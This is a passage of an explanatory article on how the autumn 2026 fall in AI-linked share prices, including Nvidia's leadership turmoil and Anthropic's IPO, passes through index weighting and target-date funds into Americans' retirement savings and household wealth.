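# How swings in AI company share prices reach household wealth, jobs and public finances

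## Index funds, retirement accounts and the market fall of autumn 2026

Companies that depend on artificial intelligence make up a large part of the US stock market's value. Nvidia designs the chips, Oracle and CoreWeave rent out computing power, and Anthropic builds AI models. The term "AI-linked companies" covers listed companies like these, whose value depends heavily on demand for AI. There is no official list, and analysts define the group differently. Millions of Americans own small pieces of these companies through their retirement savings. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia whiplash shows how much investors’ financial futures depend on tech* that this includes people who have never used a chatbot.

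### From the pay packet to the share

A share is a small, equal part of a company's ownership, and it entitles its owner to part of any profit the company pays out. People trade the shares of listed companies on an exchange, and the share price is the price of the latest trade. It changes with what buyers expect the company to earn. It also changes with interest rates, because an uncertain profit ten years away is less attractive when a safe bond pays 5 percent a year.

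A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. A fairly small amount of trading can therefore change the value of every share, including those held by people who did not trade that day. In late November 2026, Nvidia's market value jumped by about $950 billion because some shares traded at a higher price, which then applied to all the rest. Buyers did not have to spend $950 billion to cause that rise. Losses work the same way. When Nvidia's share price falls, a saver whose fund holds Nvidia is poorer on paper even if the fund has sold nothing.

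A share index is a number that tracks the share prices of a published list of companies. The S&P 500 covers about 500 large US companies, and *US stocks rise to a new record* (Choe, 2026) called it the index "at the heart of many 401(k) accounts", the main American type of workplace retirement account. Its level (7,297, say) is not an amount of money, and only changes in it matter. Each company counts in proportion to its market value, so the largest companies move the index far more than the others do. Market reports usually also quote two other US indices, the Nasdaq Composite, which leans heavily towards technology, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which follows 30 large companies and has less technology in it. Because of these differences, the three can fall by very different amounts on the same day.

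An index fund pools the money of many savers and buys the shares in an index, in the same proportions as the index. Because nobody at the fund tries to pick shares that will beat the rest, the fund is cheap to run, and savers get roughly the return of the index, minus a small fee.

Most workplace pensions take one of two forms. In a defined-contribution plan, such as a 401(k), the worker and usually the employer pay into the worker's account, and the worker retires on whatever it has grown to. All the gains and losses fall to the worker. A defined-benefit plan promises a set retirement income, usually based on salary and years of service. It also invests in shares, but if the investments fall short, the employer has to make up the difference. When the employer is a state or a city, taxpayers cover the shortfall. After a crash, a retired teacher with a defined-benefit pension still receives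 the same monthly payment, while an engineer with a 401(k) can see the loss in the account that day.

Suppose a worker earns $5,000 a month and pays 6 percent of it, or $300, into a 401(k), and the employer adds $150. The employer deducts the worker's share from their pay and sends the full $450 to the firm that runs the plan. That firm puts the money into the fund the worker picked from a short menu or, if the worker picked none, into a default fund that the employer chose. Many US employers also enrol new staff automatically, so workers may start saving without deciding to. The default fund is usually a target-date fund, which moves from shares to bonds as its owner's retirement year approaches. Roughly two-thirds of the 401(k) savers at Fidelity, a large plan provider, keep everything in one, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

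Suppose for simplicity that the $450 goes into an S&P 500 index fund. The five largest companies in the index, all technology giants, made up 29 percent of its value, according to figures from the broker Charles Schwab cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez. About $130 of the $450 therefore buys shares in those five companies, and about another $130 does the same next month, whatever the price is then. The worker, the employer and the fund manager make these purchases without assessing whether Nvidia's shares are worth their price.

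The $130 goes to whoever sold the shares, often another fund, and not to the five companies. A company receives money from investors only when it sells new shares, as many do when they first list on an exchange in an initial public offering (IPO).

### The fall of October to December 2026

The S&P 500 closed at a record 7,818.93 on 6 October 2026. The bad news that day, according to Choe, included the war with Iran, high inflation and a yield of 5.28 percent on ten-year US government bonds. But analysts expected earnings per share in the index to be nearly 30 percent higher than a year before. The index had risen 23 percent since late March, and AI-linked shares accounted for much of that rise. Nvidia was up 28.3 percent for the year, about double the gain of the broad market, and some critics were already talking about a bubble.

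The index fell slowly at first. By 14 October it had fallen on five of the six trading days since its record, and it lost 1.1 percent that day, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026). But on 11 November, five weeks after the record, the index was still less than 3 percent below that level, and it then fell for seven trading days in a row.

The first of the seven was 12 November, when Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive. Huang had admitted to an affair with a woman whom US officials have accused of ties to Chinese intelligence, and members of Congress were looking into the suspected diversion of Nvidia's advanced chips to China. Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 14 percent when trading opened but closed down 4.34 percent, and the S&P 500 lost only 0.35 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia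 CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). Two other chip companies, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) and Broadcom, each gained more than 5 percent. Investors seemed to see the problem as specific to Nvidia. "The demand for the chips is not going down," said Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital Management.

Eight days later, on Friday 20 November, investors were selling all three. AMD fell 13.3 percent, Broadcom 12.1 percent and Nvidia 13.8 percent. The S&P 500 dropped 3.7 percent to 6,910.39. That left it 11.6 percent below its record and in a "correction", a fall of at least 10 percent from the latest high. It was the first correction since March 2025 and the end of the longest losing streak since the start of the pandemic in 2020, according to NPR's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026). The Nasdaq lost 5.3 percent on the day and the Dow 1.9 percent,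 while the main indices in Japan and South Korea fell by more than 5 percent. Yet most American shares outside technology rose, including the cereal maker General Mills, which gained 3.7 percent.

Anthropic raised $81.34 billion in the largest IPO to date, selling shares at $83 each and valuing the company at $1.414 trillion (Lichtenberg 2026, *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*). On Thursday 19 November, their first day of trading, the shares reached $115.10 and closed about 17 percent above the offer price. On Friday they fell 9.1 percent to $88.30. Two days of trading are weak evidence, since new technology shares often swing widely. SpaceX, which held the previous IPO record, rose nearly 50 percent in its first three days and was below its IPO price a month later. The listing matters for pension savers because the S&P 500 contains only listed companies, so an S&P 500 fund cannot hold an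 AI laboratory's shares until the laboratory lists.

As the market fell, reporters and analysts offered several explanations. The oldest was doubt that AI will ever earn enough to justify the share prices and the spending on data centres. The midterm elections of early November had deepened this doubt, because candidates who wanted to slow data-centre construction won both federal and state races. Lichtenberg also cited higher borrowing costs (SpaceX had to offer a yield of 8.3 percent to sell $32 billion of debt) and President Trump's threat, on 20 November itself, of a "tremendous tax" on US companies that build data centres abroad. The trouble at Nvidia was another explanation.

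These explanations deserve some caution, because journalists write them within hours and nobody can test each cause separately. The timing helps a little. The index was still close to its record more than a week after the elections, so the results alone did not set off a sharp fall. AMD and Broadcom rose on the day Huang left. US government bond yields fell on 20 November, so a rise in yields cannot explain that day's selling, though more expensive credit for AI companies still might. A general loss of confidence in AI spending, triggered by the elections and the Nvidia affair, fits the pattern better and would also explain why cereal makers did well.

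On Monday 23 November, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, only days after turning down his offer to return. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that Trump had called for the decision and took credit for it. Nvidia's shares jumped 31 percent, and the S&P 500 rose 4.73 percent to 7,237.17. Technology shares as a group gained 9.03 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher* (2026). Such a large rise across the sector suggests that Huang's departure was more than a mere trigger for the earlier fall. But some rebound after seven straight losses would not be surprising. Investors also learned more about the government's attitude to Nvidia that day, when Trump said his administration had assured the company that Huang's return raised no national security concerns. The reinstatement probably did matter a good deal, but the size of the jump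 is poor evidence of how much of the earlier fall was about Huang.

AI-linked shares dropped again the next day while much of the rest of the market rose, according to Choe's *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* (2026). On Wednesday 25 November the Nasdaq was down more than 4 percent soon after the opening but recovered much of the loss by late afternoon. The week was still Wall Street's best since April 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on 30 November, the day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. By 1 December the S&P 500 had climbed to 7,404.20, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

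The index fell 1.47 percent to 7,297.07 on Friday 4 December, wiping out that week's gain, and Nvidia lost 7.81 percent. One notable piece of news was that Nvidia had missed the deadline for filing its quarterly report with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator. *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline* (Combs, 2026) attributes this to problems with the company's internal control over financial reporting, and Nvidia said that Huang's testimony to Congress had contributed to its decision to ask for more time. The other was that revenue at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal target for the quarter, according to media reports cited in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

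The OpenAI figure relates to the older worry about whether the spending will pay off, and it hurt the shares of companies with no connection to Huang. SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a gain of 15 percent to a loss of 7 percent within one trading day in Tokyo. An hour before the close in New York, savers who held the S&P 500 were down 1.5 percent even though more of the index's companies had risen than fallen, as the Associated Press reported in *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

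| Date (2026) | S&P 500 at the close | Distance below the record | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 7,818.93 | – | Record close |
| 11 November | 7,619.38 | 2.6 percent | Last close before Huang's resignation |
| 20 November | 6,910.39 | 11.6 percent | Seventh loss in a row |
| 23 November | 7,237.17 | 7.4 percent | Huang's reinstatement |
| 1 December | 7,404.20 | 5.3 percent | Recovery in AI-linked shares |
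| 4 December | 7,297.07 | 6.7 percent | Nvidia's missed deadline, OpenAI's revenue |

By that last close the index had recovered a little over two-fifths of what it lost between the record and 20 November. Its next test is the meeting of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, on 8 and 9 December, when investors expect a rise in interest rates of a quarter of a percentage point.

### Five routes from share prices to people

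A fall in share prices can affect people in five ways. First, accounts that hold shares lose value the same day. Second, people whose accounts have shrunk may spend less, which reduces other people's income. Third, companies that find it harder to raise money may build less and hire fewer people. Fourth, governments collect less tax when investors have smaller profits to declare. Fifth, taxpayers may eventually have to cover the losses of public pension funds. Someone who owns no shares, directly or through a fund, can be affected only in the last four ways.

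## How weighting by market value concentrates an index in AI companies

How much an index fund loses when AI-linked shares fall depends on how much of the index those shares make up. No committee sets that proportion. Under market-value weighting, the method of the S&P 500, a company's weight is simply its share of the total market value of all the companies in the index. (The calculation counts only shares that the public can trade.)

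### Index arithmetic

The return of the index over a day or a year is the sum of each company's weight times that company's own return:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here w₁ is the first company's weight at the start of the period, r₁ is the percentage change in its share price, and n is the number of companies. By the end of the period the weights have changed too. The first company's new weight is

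w₁ × (1 + r₁) / (1 + R)

so a company gains weight whenever its shares rise by more than the index does.

Suppose a company makes up 5 percent of the index and its share price doubles while all other prices stay the same. The index rises by 5 percent, and the company's weight goes from 5 to 9.5 percent (10 divided by 105). An index fund doesn't need to buy any shares to match the new weight, because the shares it already holds have doubled in value. If the price then halves, the index falls by 4.8 percent. A saver who invested before the rise is back where they started, but one who invested after it has lost 4.8 percent.

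In the Charles Schwab figures that Quiroz-Gutierrez cited, the five largest companies make up 29 percent of the index and the ten largest make up 39 percent. If shares in the five largest fell by 40 percent and no other share moved, the index would fall by 0.29 × 40 = 11.6 percent, and a saver with $100,000 in an index fund would lose $11,600. If shares in all ten fell by 40 percent, the loss would be 15.6 percent.

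The index really was 11.6 percent below its record on 20 November, but the match is a coincidence. Even Nvidia had lost only a little over 25 percent since the scandal around its chief executive broke, and hundreds of other share prices had also moved. Many combinations of price changes produce the same fall in the index, including one in which every share falls by 11.6 percent.

### Two days in November

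Most shares outside technology rose on 20 November, NPR reported, but the index still fell 3.7 percent because technology companies have such a large weight in it. The sector made up about 38 percent of the index in mid-November, according to *Beneath the Index*, from the newsletter Der Stieg (2026). It fell 7.3 percent that day, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks are sharply lower* (2026), which took about 2.8 percentage points off the index. Four chip makers (Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron and AMD), which together made up about 12 percent of the index, accounted for roughly 1.6 of those points.

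The part of the index outside technology also fell that day, by about 1.5 percent on average, weighted by value. Consumer staples, the sector that includes food makers, was the only one of the eleven sectors to rise, and it gained just 0.7 percent. Industrial companies lost 3.1 percent. The Russell 2000, an index of small companies, lost 2.9 percent, which suggests that most shares were not rising.

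Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that Nvidia's 31 percent gain in the rebound on Monday 23 November "lifted the S&P 500 by 4.7%". To do that alone, Nvidia would have needed a weight of 15 percent in the index (4.7 divided by 31).

Nvidia's real weight can be worked out from Der Stieg's weekly tables, which show how many index points each company added or subtracted. A company's points equal its weight times its return times the starting level of the index. Der Stieg reported that Nvidia gained 19.88 percent and contributed 83.13 points in the week when the index started at 6,910.39, which implies a weight of 6.1 percent on 20 November. The same calculation using the table for the week to 13 November, adjusted for later price changes, gives 5.5 percent.

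Multiplying either weight by Nvidia's 31.5 percent gain gives a contribution of 1.7 to 1.9 percentage points, or about 36 to 40 percent of the day's rise. The rest of the index still gained about 3 percent. Nvidia also accounted for less than half of the increase in value of the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange. That index added more than $2 trillion that day, according to The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026), and Nvidia added about $950 billion.

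Quiroz-Gutierrez's sentence could still be right in a looser sense, if the news from Nvidia made investors buy shares in other companies too. An index of semiconductor shares gained 14 percent, Meta 6.6 percent and Alphabet, Google's parent company, 6.3 percent. But the Associated Press' *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026) reported that futures trading had pointed to a rise before the announcement. Xinhua's *US stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026) reported that oil prices also dropped sharply that day, and cheaper oil helps many companies that have nothing to do with chips. Index weights can show how much of the rise came through Nvidia's own shares, but not how much of the rest Nvidia caused.

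### Concentration since 1990

RBC Wealth Management's *The Narrowing Of Focus* reports that the ten largest companies made up about 19 percent of the S&P 500 in 1990 and 23 percent at the end of 2000. The technology boom of the late 1990s had already begun to reverse by then. The bank Chase put the top ten's share at roughly 38 percent in July 2026, about 10 percentage points above that of the dot-com era's leaders, which implies a dot-com peak of around 28 percent.

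Concentration declined after that boom and was still low in 2015, when the ten largest companies made up 17 percent of the index, according to Carlson's *It's a Concentrated World* (2026). Their share then rose quickly, to 23 percent in August 2019 and 36 percent in August 2024, according to the investment firm MFS (2024). By mid-2025 it was almost 40 percent, a level last seen in the mid-1960s, according to Edwards and Didio's *In the Shadows of Giants*, written for S&P Dow Jones Indices, the company that runs the index.

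It has since stayed near that level, though sources disagree on the exact figure. *Is the S&P 500 still diversified?* (Greenberg, 2026) gave a record 43 percent for the same month for which Chase gave 38 percent. Such gaps can arise when one source counts all of a company's shares and another counts only those the public can trade, or when the dates differ by a few weeks. A difference of two or three points between two sources is therefore weak evidence of a real change.

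The share of the top ten is also a blunt measure, because it would be the same if one company had 30 percent and nine had 1 percent each. Analysts therefore also use the effective number of companies, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights:

N = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

FTSE Russell's *Different perspectives on global stock market concentration* describes the effective number of companies in an index as the number an equally weighted index would need to be as concentrated as the real one. An index of two companies has an effective number of 2 if each makes up half of it, and about 1.2 if one makes up 90 percent and the other 10 percent.

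Der Stieg's table for the week to 13 November allows a rough calculation for late 2026. It implies weights of 7.7 percent for Apple, 7.6 for Nvidia, 5.9 for Microsoft, 4.5 for Alphabet and 3.6 for Amazon. Broadcom, Meta, Eli Lilly, Tesla and Micron follow with between 1.5 and 2.4 percent each. The five largest add up to 29 percent and the ten largest to 39 percent, the same as Schwab's figures. The squares of the ten weights sum to 0.0204. If the remaining companies were all the same size, they would add only 0.0008, and the effective number of companies would be 47. Because their sizes differ, the true figure is lower, probably in the low 40s, which means that the index of about 500 companies is about as concentrated as one split equally among 40-odd.

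The estimate for 2000 is rougher and depends on the weights having followed the same pattern as today. The ten largest companies made up 28 percent of the index at the peak and 23 percent at the end of the year, which gives effective numbers of about 70 and 90, respectively. Both numbers would be higher if the largest companies were closer to one another in size than today's are, as they may have been. Either way, the index is more concentrated now than in the dot-com boom.

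### Which companies count as AI-linked

None of these measures isolates AI companies. The ten largest companies include Eli Lilly, which makes medicines. Apple, the largest, earns most of its money from phones, and its shares rose 4 percent in the week to 13 November, while Nvidia's fell nearly 13 percent. Counting Apple as AI-linked raises the AI-linked share of the index by almost eight percentage points.

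The table compares several groups of companies, using index weights from the start of that week. The press most often uses the "Magnificent Seven", seven large technology companies. Marketplace's *Your retirement account is probably invested in AI* (2026) puts their weight at a "third" of the index, which agrees with the table. The last column shows how far the index would fall if the group fell by 40 percent and no other share moved.

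| Group | Share of the S&P 500 | Fall in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Four chip makers: Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron, AMD | 13 percent | 5 percent |
| The four chip makers plus Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which buy chips for their data centres | 29 percent | 12 percent |
| Magnificent Seven: Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Tesla | 33 percent | 13 percent |
| Technology sector | 38 percent | 15 percent |
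| Ten largest companies | 39 percent | 16 percent |
| Technology sector plus Alphabet, Amazon and Meta | 48 percent | 19 percent |

The official technology sector leaves out Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which spend heavily on AI but which index providers place under communication services or consumer goods. It also includes many software and equipment companies with only a loose connection to AI. The 29 percent in the second row is probably the best match for companies whose value depends heavily on AI demand, but Microsoft and Amazon would still have large businesses without that demand.

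The share prices of some companies outside technology also move with AI spending. GE Vernova, which helps supply power to data centres, fell nearly 13 percent in the week to 20 November and rose 8.2 percent on the following Monday. Data centre building has raised demand for Caterpillar's construction machines, and its shares fell 15 percent and then rose 7.2 percent over the same periods. On 20 November alone, the optical-products company Corning fell 10.9 percent and Bloom Energy, another power supplier, fell 15.3 percent.

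A share that falls on such days does not necessarily belong in the AI group, because shares also fall together for other reasons, such as higher interest rates. Industrial companies make up nearly 8 percent of the index. In the week to 4 December, which ended with a sell-off in AI shares, they rose 3.34 percent and gave the index its largest boost of any sector, according to Der Stieg. The AI group should include GE Vernova, but not the whole industrial sector.

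### World indices and equal weights

A fund that follows a world index puts a smaller share of its money into each American company than an S&P 500 fund does. If the S&P 500 companies make up 60 percent of a world index, the five largest make up about 17 percent of it instead of 29, and the saver loses about 7 percent when their shares fall by 40 percent. But a world index also includes foreign chip makers such as Taiwan's TSMC, so the saver's exposure to AI falls by less than the five companies' share does. Technology companies were providing over half of the 2026 profit growth in the MSCI ACWI, a widely used world index, according to Schwab Asset Management's *Equity Diversification in an Era of Concentration*.

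Moving money from the US into a single other country can make a portfolio more concentrated. In a comparison of national markets that Carlson cites, only Japan's and India's were less concentrated than the American one. In South Korea, the ten largest companies make up around 80 percent of the market, and the top two, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, make up almost half. Both make memory chips for AI data centres.

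An equal-weighted index gives every company the same weight, about 0.2 percent in the S&P 500. If the five largest companies fell by 40 percent, the index would lose only 0.4 percent. To keep the weights equal, a fund tracking the index must regularly sell shares that have risen and buy shares that have fallen. This trading costs money, and the fund misses part of a long rise in the largest companies. The equal-weighted index did better than the standard index in February 2026, when worries about an AI bubble weakened the largest technology shares (Scheid, 2026, *Market dispersion widens as mega-caps stumble, equal-weight index takes lead*).

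An equal-weighted index does not always do much better than the standard one when a very large company's shares fall. In the week to 13 November, Nvidia's fall alone took 71 points off the standard S&P 500, but Broadcom, AMD and Micron each rose by more than 12 percent. The standard index gained 2.51 percent and the equal-weighted version 2.56 percent. Equal weighting protects savers from trouble at a few very large companies, but it helps less when investors also sell power suppliers and machine makers, or small companies in general.

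### Is concentration a risk?

This concentration is worrying mainly because the largest companies depend on the same source of demand. Nvidia's revenue comes largely from Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, which buy its chips in the hope that their own customers will pay for AI. If those customers pay less than expected, the four companies lose revenue and cut their orders, so Nvidia loses revenue too. Schwab Asset Management calls this "circularity" and considers it the real danger.

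A simple formula helps to separate the size of the companies from their common exposure. If all shares are equally volatile and any two of them have the same correlation (a measure of how closely they move together, from 0 for no link to 1 for moving in step), then

index volatility = share volatility × √(c + (1 − c)/N)

where c is the correlation and N the effective number of companies. Take a share volatility of 30 percent a year and a correlation of 0.3. With an effective number of 90, as at the end of 2000, the volatility of the index is 16.6 percent. With 44 it is 16.9 percent, hardly any higher. But if the correlation rises to 0.5, volatility goes up to 21.5 percent. Real shares are not so uniform, and the largest companies today are more volatile than many of those they displaced. Still, the example suggests that a low effective number does little harm by itself, and that much depends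 on whether the big companies fall together.

Research on actual prices supports this. *Structural Concentration in Weighted Networks* (2026) tracked the daily returns of 20 of the largest S&P 500 companies from 2015 to 2024 and built a measure that combines their weights with the links between their returns. The measure rose from about 0.10 in mid-2015 to between 0.16 and 0.21 in 2017–2020. The study held the weights fixed, so the whole increase came from changes in how the shares moved together. According to the study, an investor who looked only at the sum of squared weights would underestimate the effect of these links on risk by more than half.

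Those who are less worried point to profits. Carlson notes that the ten largest companies earn almost 40 percent of the S&P 500's profits, about the same as their share of its value. Advisorpedia's *Record Market Highs Are Masking Growing Concentration Risks in Portfolios* puts their share of profits lower, at just over one-third. Even on that figure, investors pay only about a quarter more for a dollar of profit at the ten largest companies than at the others. The Associated Press reported that earnings per share in the index were on course to be nearly 33 percent higher for the summer of 2026 than a year earlier, which would be the third quarter in a row with growth above 25 percent.

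This is a good answer to the claim that the weights rest on enthusiasm alone, but a weaker one to the worry about common demand, because the profits depend on that demand too. Accounting rules also make total profits look higher during a building boom. When Microsoft buys chips, Nvidia books the revenue at once, while Microsoft spreads the cost over several years. If orders stopped, Nvidia's profit would drop quickly and Microsoft would still have old costs to deduct. Advisorpedia also points out that share prices went through corrections in the 18 months to mid-2026 even though earnings remained impressive.

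The other reassuring argument is historical. Mauboussin and Callahan (2024), of Morgan Stanley, found that the S&P 500 had above-average returns when concentration was rising and below-average returns when it was falling. Carlson concludes that concentration is a feature of rising markets, and McGeever writes in *U.S. stock concentration* that it is "not necessarily an accident waiting to happen". But the finding compares returns and concentration over the same period, so to profit from it an investor would have to know in advance whether concentration would rise or fall.

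There is little evidence on whether high concentration predicts poor returns. Edwards and Didio, who went back to the ten largest companies of 1965, call the relationship between concentration and market performance "nuanced". *The Fallacy of Concentration*, a study published by the financial company State Street, uses daily data from January 1998 to May 2025 to argue against treating concentration as a risk in itself. That period covers the end of one technology boom, the long decline in concentration after it and a new rise that was still going on when the data ended. With so few episodes, it would be hard to detect or rule out a link between high concentration and later losses.

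## What retirement savers own and what they lose when AI shares fall

A saver whose whole account is in an S&P 500 fund loses the same percentage as the index. Most American workers own a broader mix that also includes foreign shares and bonds.

### Default enrolment and target-date funds

Default enrolment, which signs new workers up for a retirement plan unless they opt out, spread quickly after the Pension Protection Act of 2006 removed some of the legal risks for employers. The share of Vanguard-administered plans using it rose from 10 percent in 2006 to 61 percent in 2025, according to Vanguard's *How America Saves* (2026). In plans with default enrolment, 94 percent of eligible workers save, compared with 64 percent in plans where workers have to sign up themselves.

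Among Vanguard plans with an officially designated default fund, 98 percent use a target-date fund as the default. At the end of 2025, 61 percent of Vanguard's savers had their whole account in a single target-date fund, up from 2 percent in 2005. Only 1 percent of those savers made any trade in 2025.

A target-date fund is named for the approximate year its owner expects to retire, so a worker who is 30 in 2026 and expects to retire at 65 would typically get a 2060 fund. The manager follows a published schedule, called a glide path, that sets the split between shares and bonds for each age. Vanguard's funds hold about 90 percent in shares until the owner is around 40. The manager then gradually sells shares until they make up about half the fund at 65 and 30 percent at about 72.

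Managers follow this schedule because a young worker's main asset is decades of future wages, which a fall in share prices usually does not reduce, while a retiree has no wages. But a retirement can last 25 years or more, and a fund without shares might not keep up with inflation for that long, so managers keep a good part of the money in shares even after the target date.

Managers of target-date funds disagree about how much to keep in shares as savers near retirement, and some savers lost heavily in 2008 as a result. Funds for people who planned to retire in 2010 lost about a quarter of their value that year on average, and the worst lost about 41 percent, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Many of these savers had probably assumed that a fund with their retirement year in its name would be safe by then.

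Still, target-date funds replaced arrangements that were often worse. In 2005, 13 percent of Vanguard's savers held no shares, and 18 percent had more than a fifth of their account in their own employer's shares. Both figures had fallen to 2 percent by 2025.

### Look-through exposure

Look-through exposure is the part of an account that is invested in a given group of companies once every fund is opened up. For AI-linked companies it is roughly

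exposure = e × u × a

where e is the share of the account in equities (company shares of any kind), u is the share of those equities in large US companies, and a is the weight of AI-linked companies among those large companies. A reasonable value for a is 29 percent, the weight in the S&P 500 of the four largest chip makers plus Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. For a saver wholly in an S&P 500 fund, e and u are both 1, and the exposure is 29 percent.

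Vanguard's target-date funds put about 60 percent of their equities in US shares, and S&P 500 companies make up around seven-eighths of the US market by value, so about 52 percent of the funds' equities are in S&P 500 companies. AI companies account for 29 percent of the S&P 500. At age 30, a saver's fund is 90 percent equities, so its exposure to AI companies is 0.90 × 0.52 × 0.29, or 13.6 percent. At age 64, the fund is about 52 percent equities, and the exposure is 7.8 percent.

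The table shows what each saver loses if share prices fall by 12 percent or by 35 percent. The smaller fall is about as much as the S&P 500 had lost by 20 November. Only AI-linked shares fall in the middle columns, while all shares fall equally in the last two.

| Saver | Exposure to AI-linked companies | AI-linked shares fall 12% | AI-linked shares fall 35% | All shares fall 12% | All shares fall 35% |
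|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, target-date fund | 13.6% | 1.6% | 4.8% | 10.8% | 31.5% |
| Aged 64, target-date fund | 7.8% | 0.9% | 2.7% | 6.2% | 18.2% |
| Any age, S&P 500 fund only | 29% | 3.5% | 10.2% | 12% | 35% |

In a 35 percent fall, the 64-year-old loses 2.7 percent of the account if the fall stays within eight companies and 18.2 percent if it spreads to all shares. The loss in a real AI-led fall would probably be between those two figures, because other shares tend to fall too, though by less. For someone with a diversified fund, how far a fall spreads matters more than Nvidia's exact weight in the fund.

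The formula leaves out foreign companies such as TSMC and Samsung. If a tenth of the foreign shares in the fund were AI-linked, the exposure would be 3.6 percentage points higher at age 30 and about 2 points higher at 64. Using a broader American group instead, made up of the whole technology sector plus Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, raises the exposure to 22 percent at 30 and 13 percent at 64. Together, these companies make up 48 percent of the S&P 500.

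The figures in the table also depend on bonds keeping their value, which they did not do in 2022. Interest rates rose sharply that year, pushing down the prices of both shares and bonds. The S&P 500 lost about 18 percent, dividends included. Vanguard's savers had a little under three-quarters of their money in shares, so they would have lost about 13 percent on average if bonds had kept their value. They lost 15.8 percent. Vanguard's fund for people who had retired lost almost 13 percent, not far from the 17 to 18 percent that its funds for the youngest savers lost. Bonds would probably protect older savers better in a fall caused by disappointment with AI, since investors often move into government bonds when they lose confidence in shares. US government bond prices rose on 20 November, as yields fell. If rising interest rates caused the fall in shares, bonds would be more likely to lose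 value too, as they did in 2022.

### Who owns the shares

Every three years the Federal Reserve asks thousands of American families about their finances. In the 2025 survey, 56 percent of families owned shares in some form, down from 58 percent in 2022, and 19 percent owned shares of individual companies directly (Beren, 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*). A Gallup poll of April 2026, cited by The Motley Fool, similarly found that 58 percent of adults owned shares.

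Share ownership rises steeply with income. In the 2022 survey, about a third of families in the lower half by income owned shares, compared with nearly four-fifths of the next 40 percent and 95 percent of the top tenth. Among families in the lower half that owned shares, the median holding was only $12,600, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *58% of Americans Own Stocks* (2026).

The average balance overstates what a typical saver has, because a small number of large accounts pull it up. Among Vanguard's savers, the average balance at the end of 2025 was $167,970 and the median was $44,115. One saver in four had less than $10,000, and 18 percent had $250,000 or more, according to InvestmentNews' *Auto-enrollment, retirement plan adoption rates hit new highs in 2025, says Vanguard*. Slightly older Vanguard figures in 24/7 Wall St.'s *The $110,000 Illusion* (2026) also show the average above the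 median within each age group.

| Age | Average balance (rounded) | Median balance (rounded) | Average divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | $6,900 | $1,900 | 3.5 |
| 35 to 44 | $103,600 | $40,000 | 2.6 |
| 55 to 64 | $271,300 | $95,600 | 2.8 |

These balances are for single accounts, and many people have others from earlier jobs. If all shares fell by 35 percent, a 64-year-old with the median balance in a target-date fund would lose about $17,400. A 30-year-old with $20,000 would lose $6,300, which is a larger share of the account.

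The richest tenth of households own 88 percent of the shares and mutual funds held outside retirement accounts, and the bottom half own 0.6 percent, according to Federal Reserve data for the second quarter of 2026 reported by Liverance (2026) in *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5 American*. Retirement accounts are spread more evenly, and including them lowers the top tenth's share to about 82 percent.

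Households held $74.03 trillion of shares at the end of June 2026 (Ehsan, 2026, *American Households Own More of the Stock Market Than at Any Time*). A 12 percent fall in the value of all those shares would cost households $8.9 trillion, less than the record $10.71 trillion their holdings gained in the second quarter alone (Peck and Phillips, 2026, *AI wealth effect*). The richest tenth of households would lose about $7.3 trillion and everyone else $1.6 trillion.

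Estimates of how much American household wealth is in shares range from about a fifth to almost half. The Economist's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark*, from late 2025, put it at 21 percent without giving a definition. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) put it at 33 percent, or $67.77 trillion, at the end of 2025. Economist Menzie Chinn's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now*, published on Econbrowser in November 2026, gave 31 percent.

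Most of the disagreement comes from whether estimates count shares held in mutual funds and retirement accounts as well as those households own directly, and whether they divide by households' total assets or by their net worth, which is assets minus debts. Axios seems to have divided by total assets. If $67.77 trillion is 33 percent of the total, the total must be about $205 trillion. PYMNTS's *US Household Wealth Reaches Record $180 Trillion* puts net worth about $25 trillion lower, and most of that gap is mortgages and other debts.

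| Shares counted | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Held directly ($44.0 trillion, early 2026) | All assets ($205 trillion) | 21% |
| Held directly | Net worth ($180 trillion) | 24% |
| Held directly or in mutual funds (Econbrowser) | Net worth | 31% |
| All, including retirement accounts ($67.8 trillion, end of 2025) | All assets | 33% |
| All, including retirement accounts | Net worth | 38% |
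| All, including retirement accounts ($74.0 trillion, mid-2026) | Financial assets only, without houses (Ehsan) | 48% |

The percentages are approximate because their dates differ by a few months. But The Economist's 21 percent matches direct holdings, while figures near 40 percent include retirement accounts and divide by net worth. The broader count is the right one for judging how a crash would affect retirement savers, since most of them own their shares through funds. Under any of these definitions, the percentage is higher than in 2000, when Chinn's measure was 26 percent.

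### France, Britain and Australia

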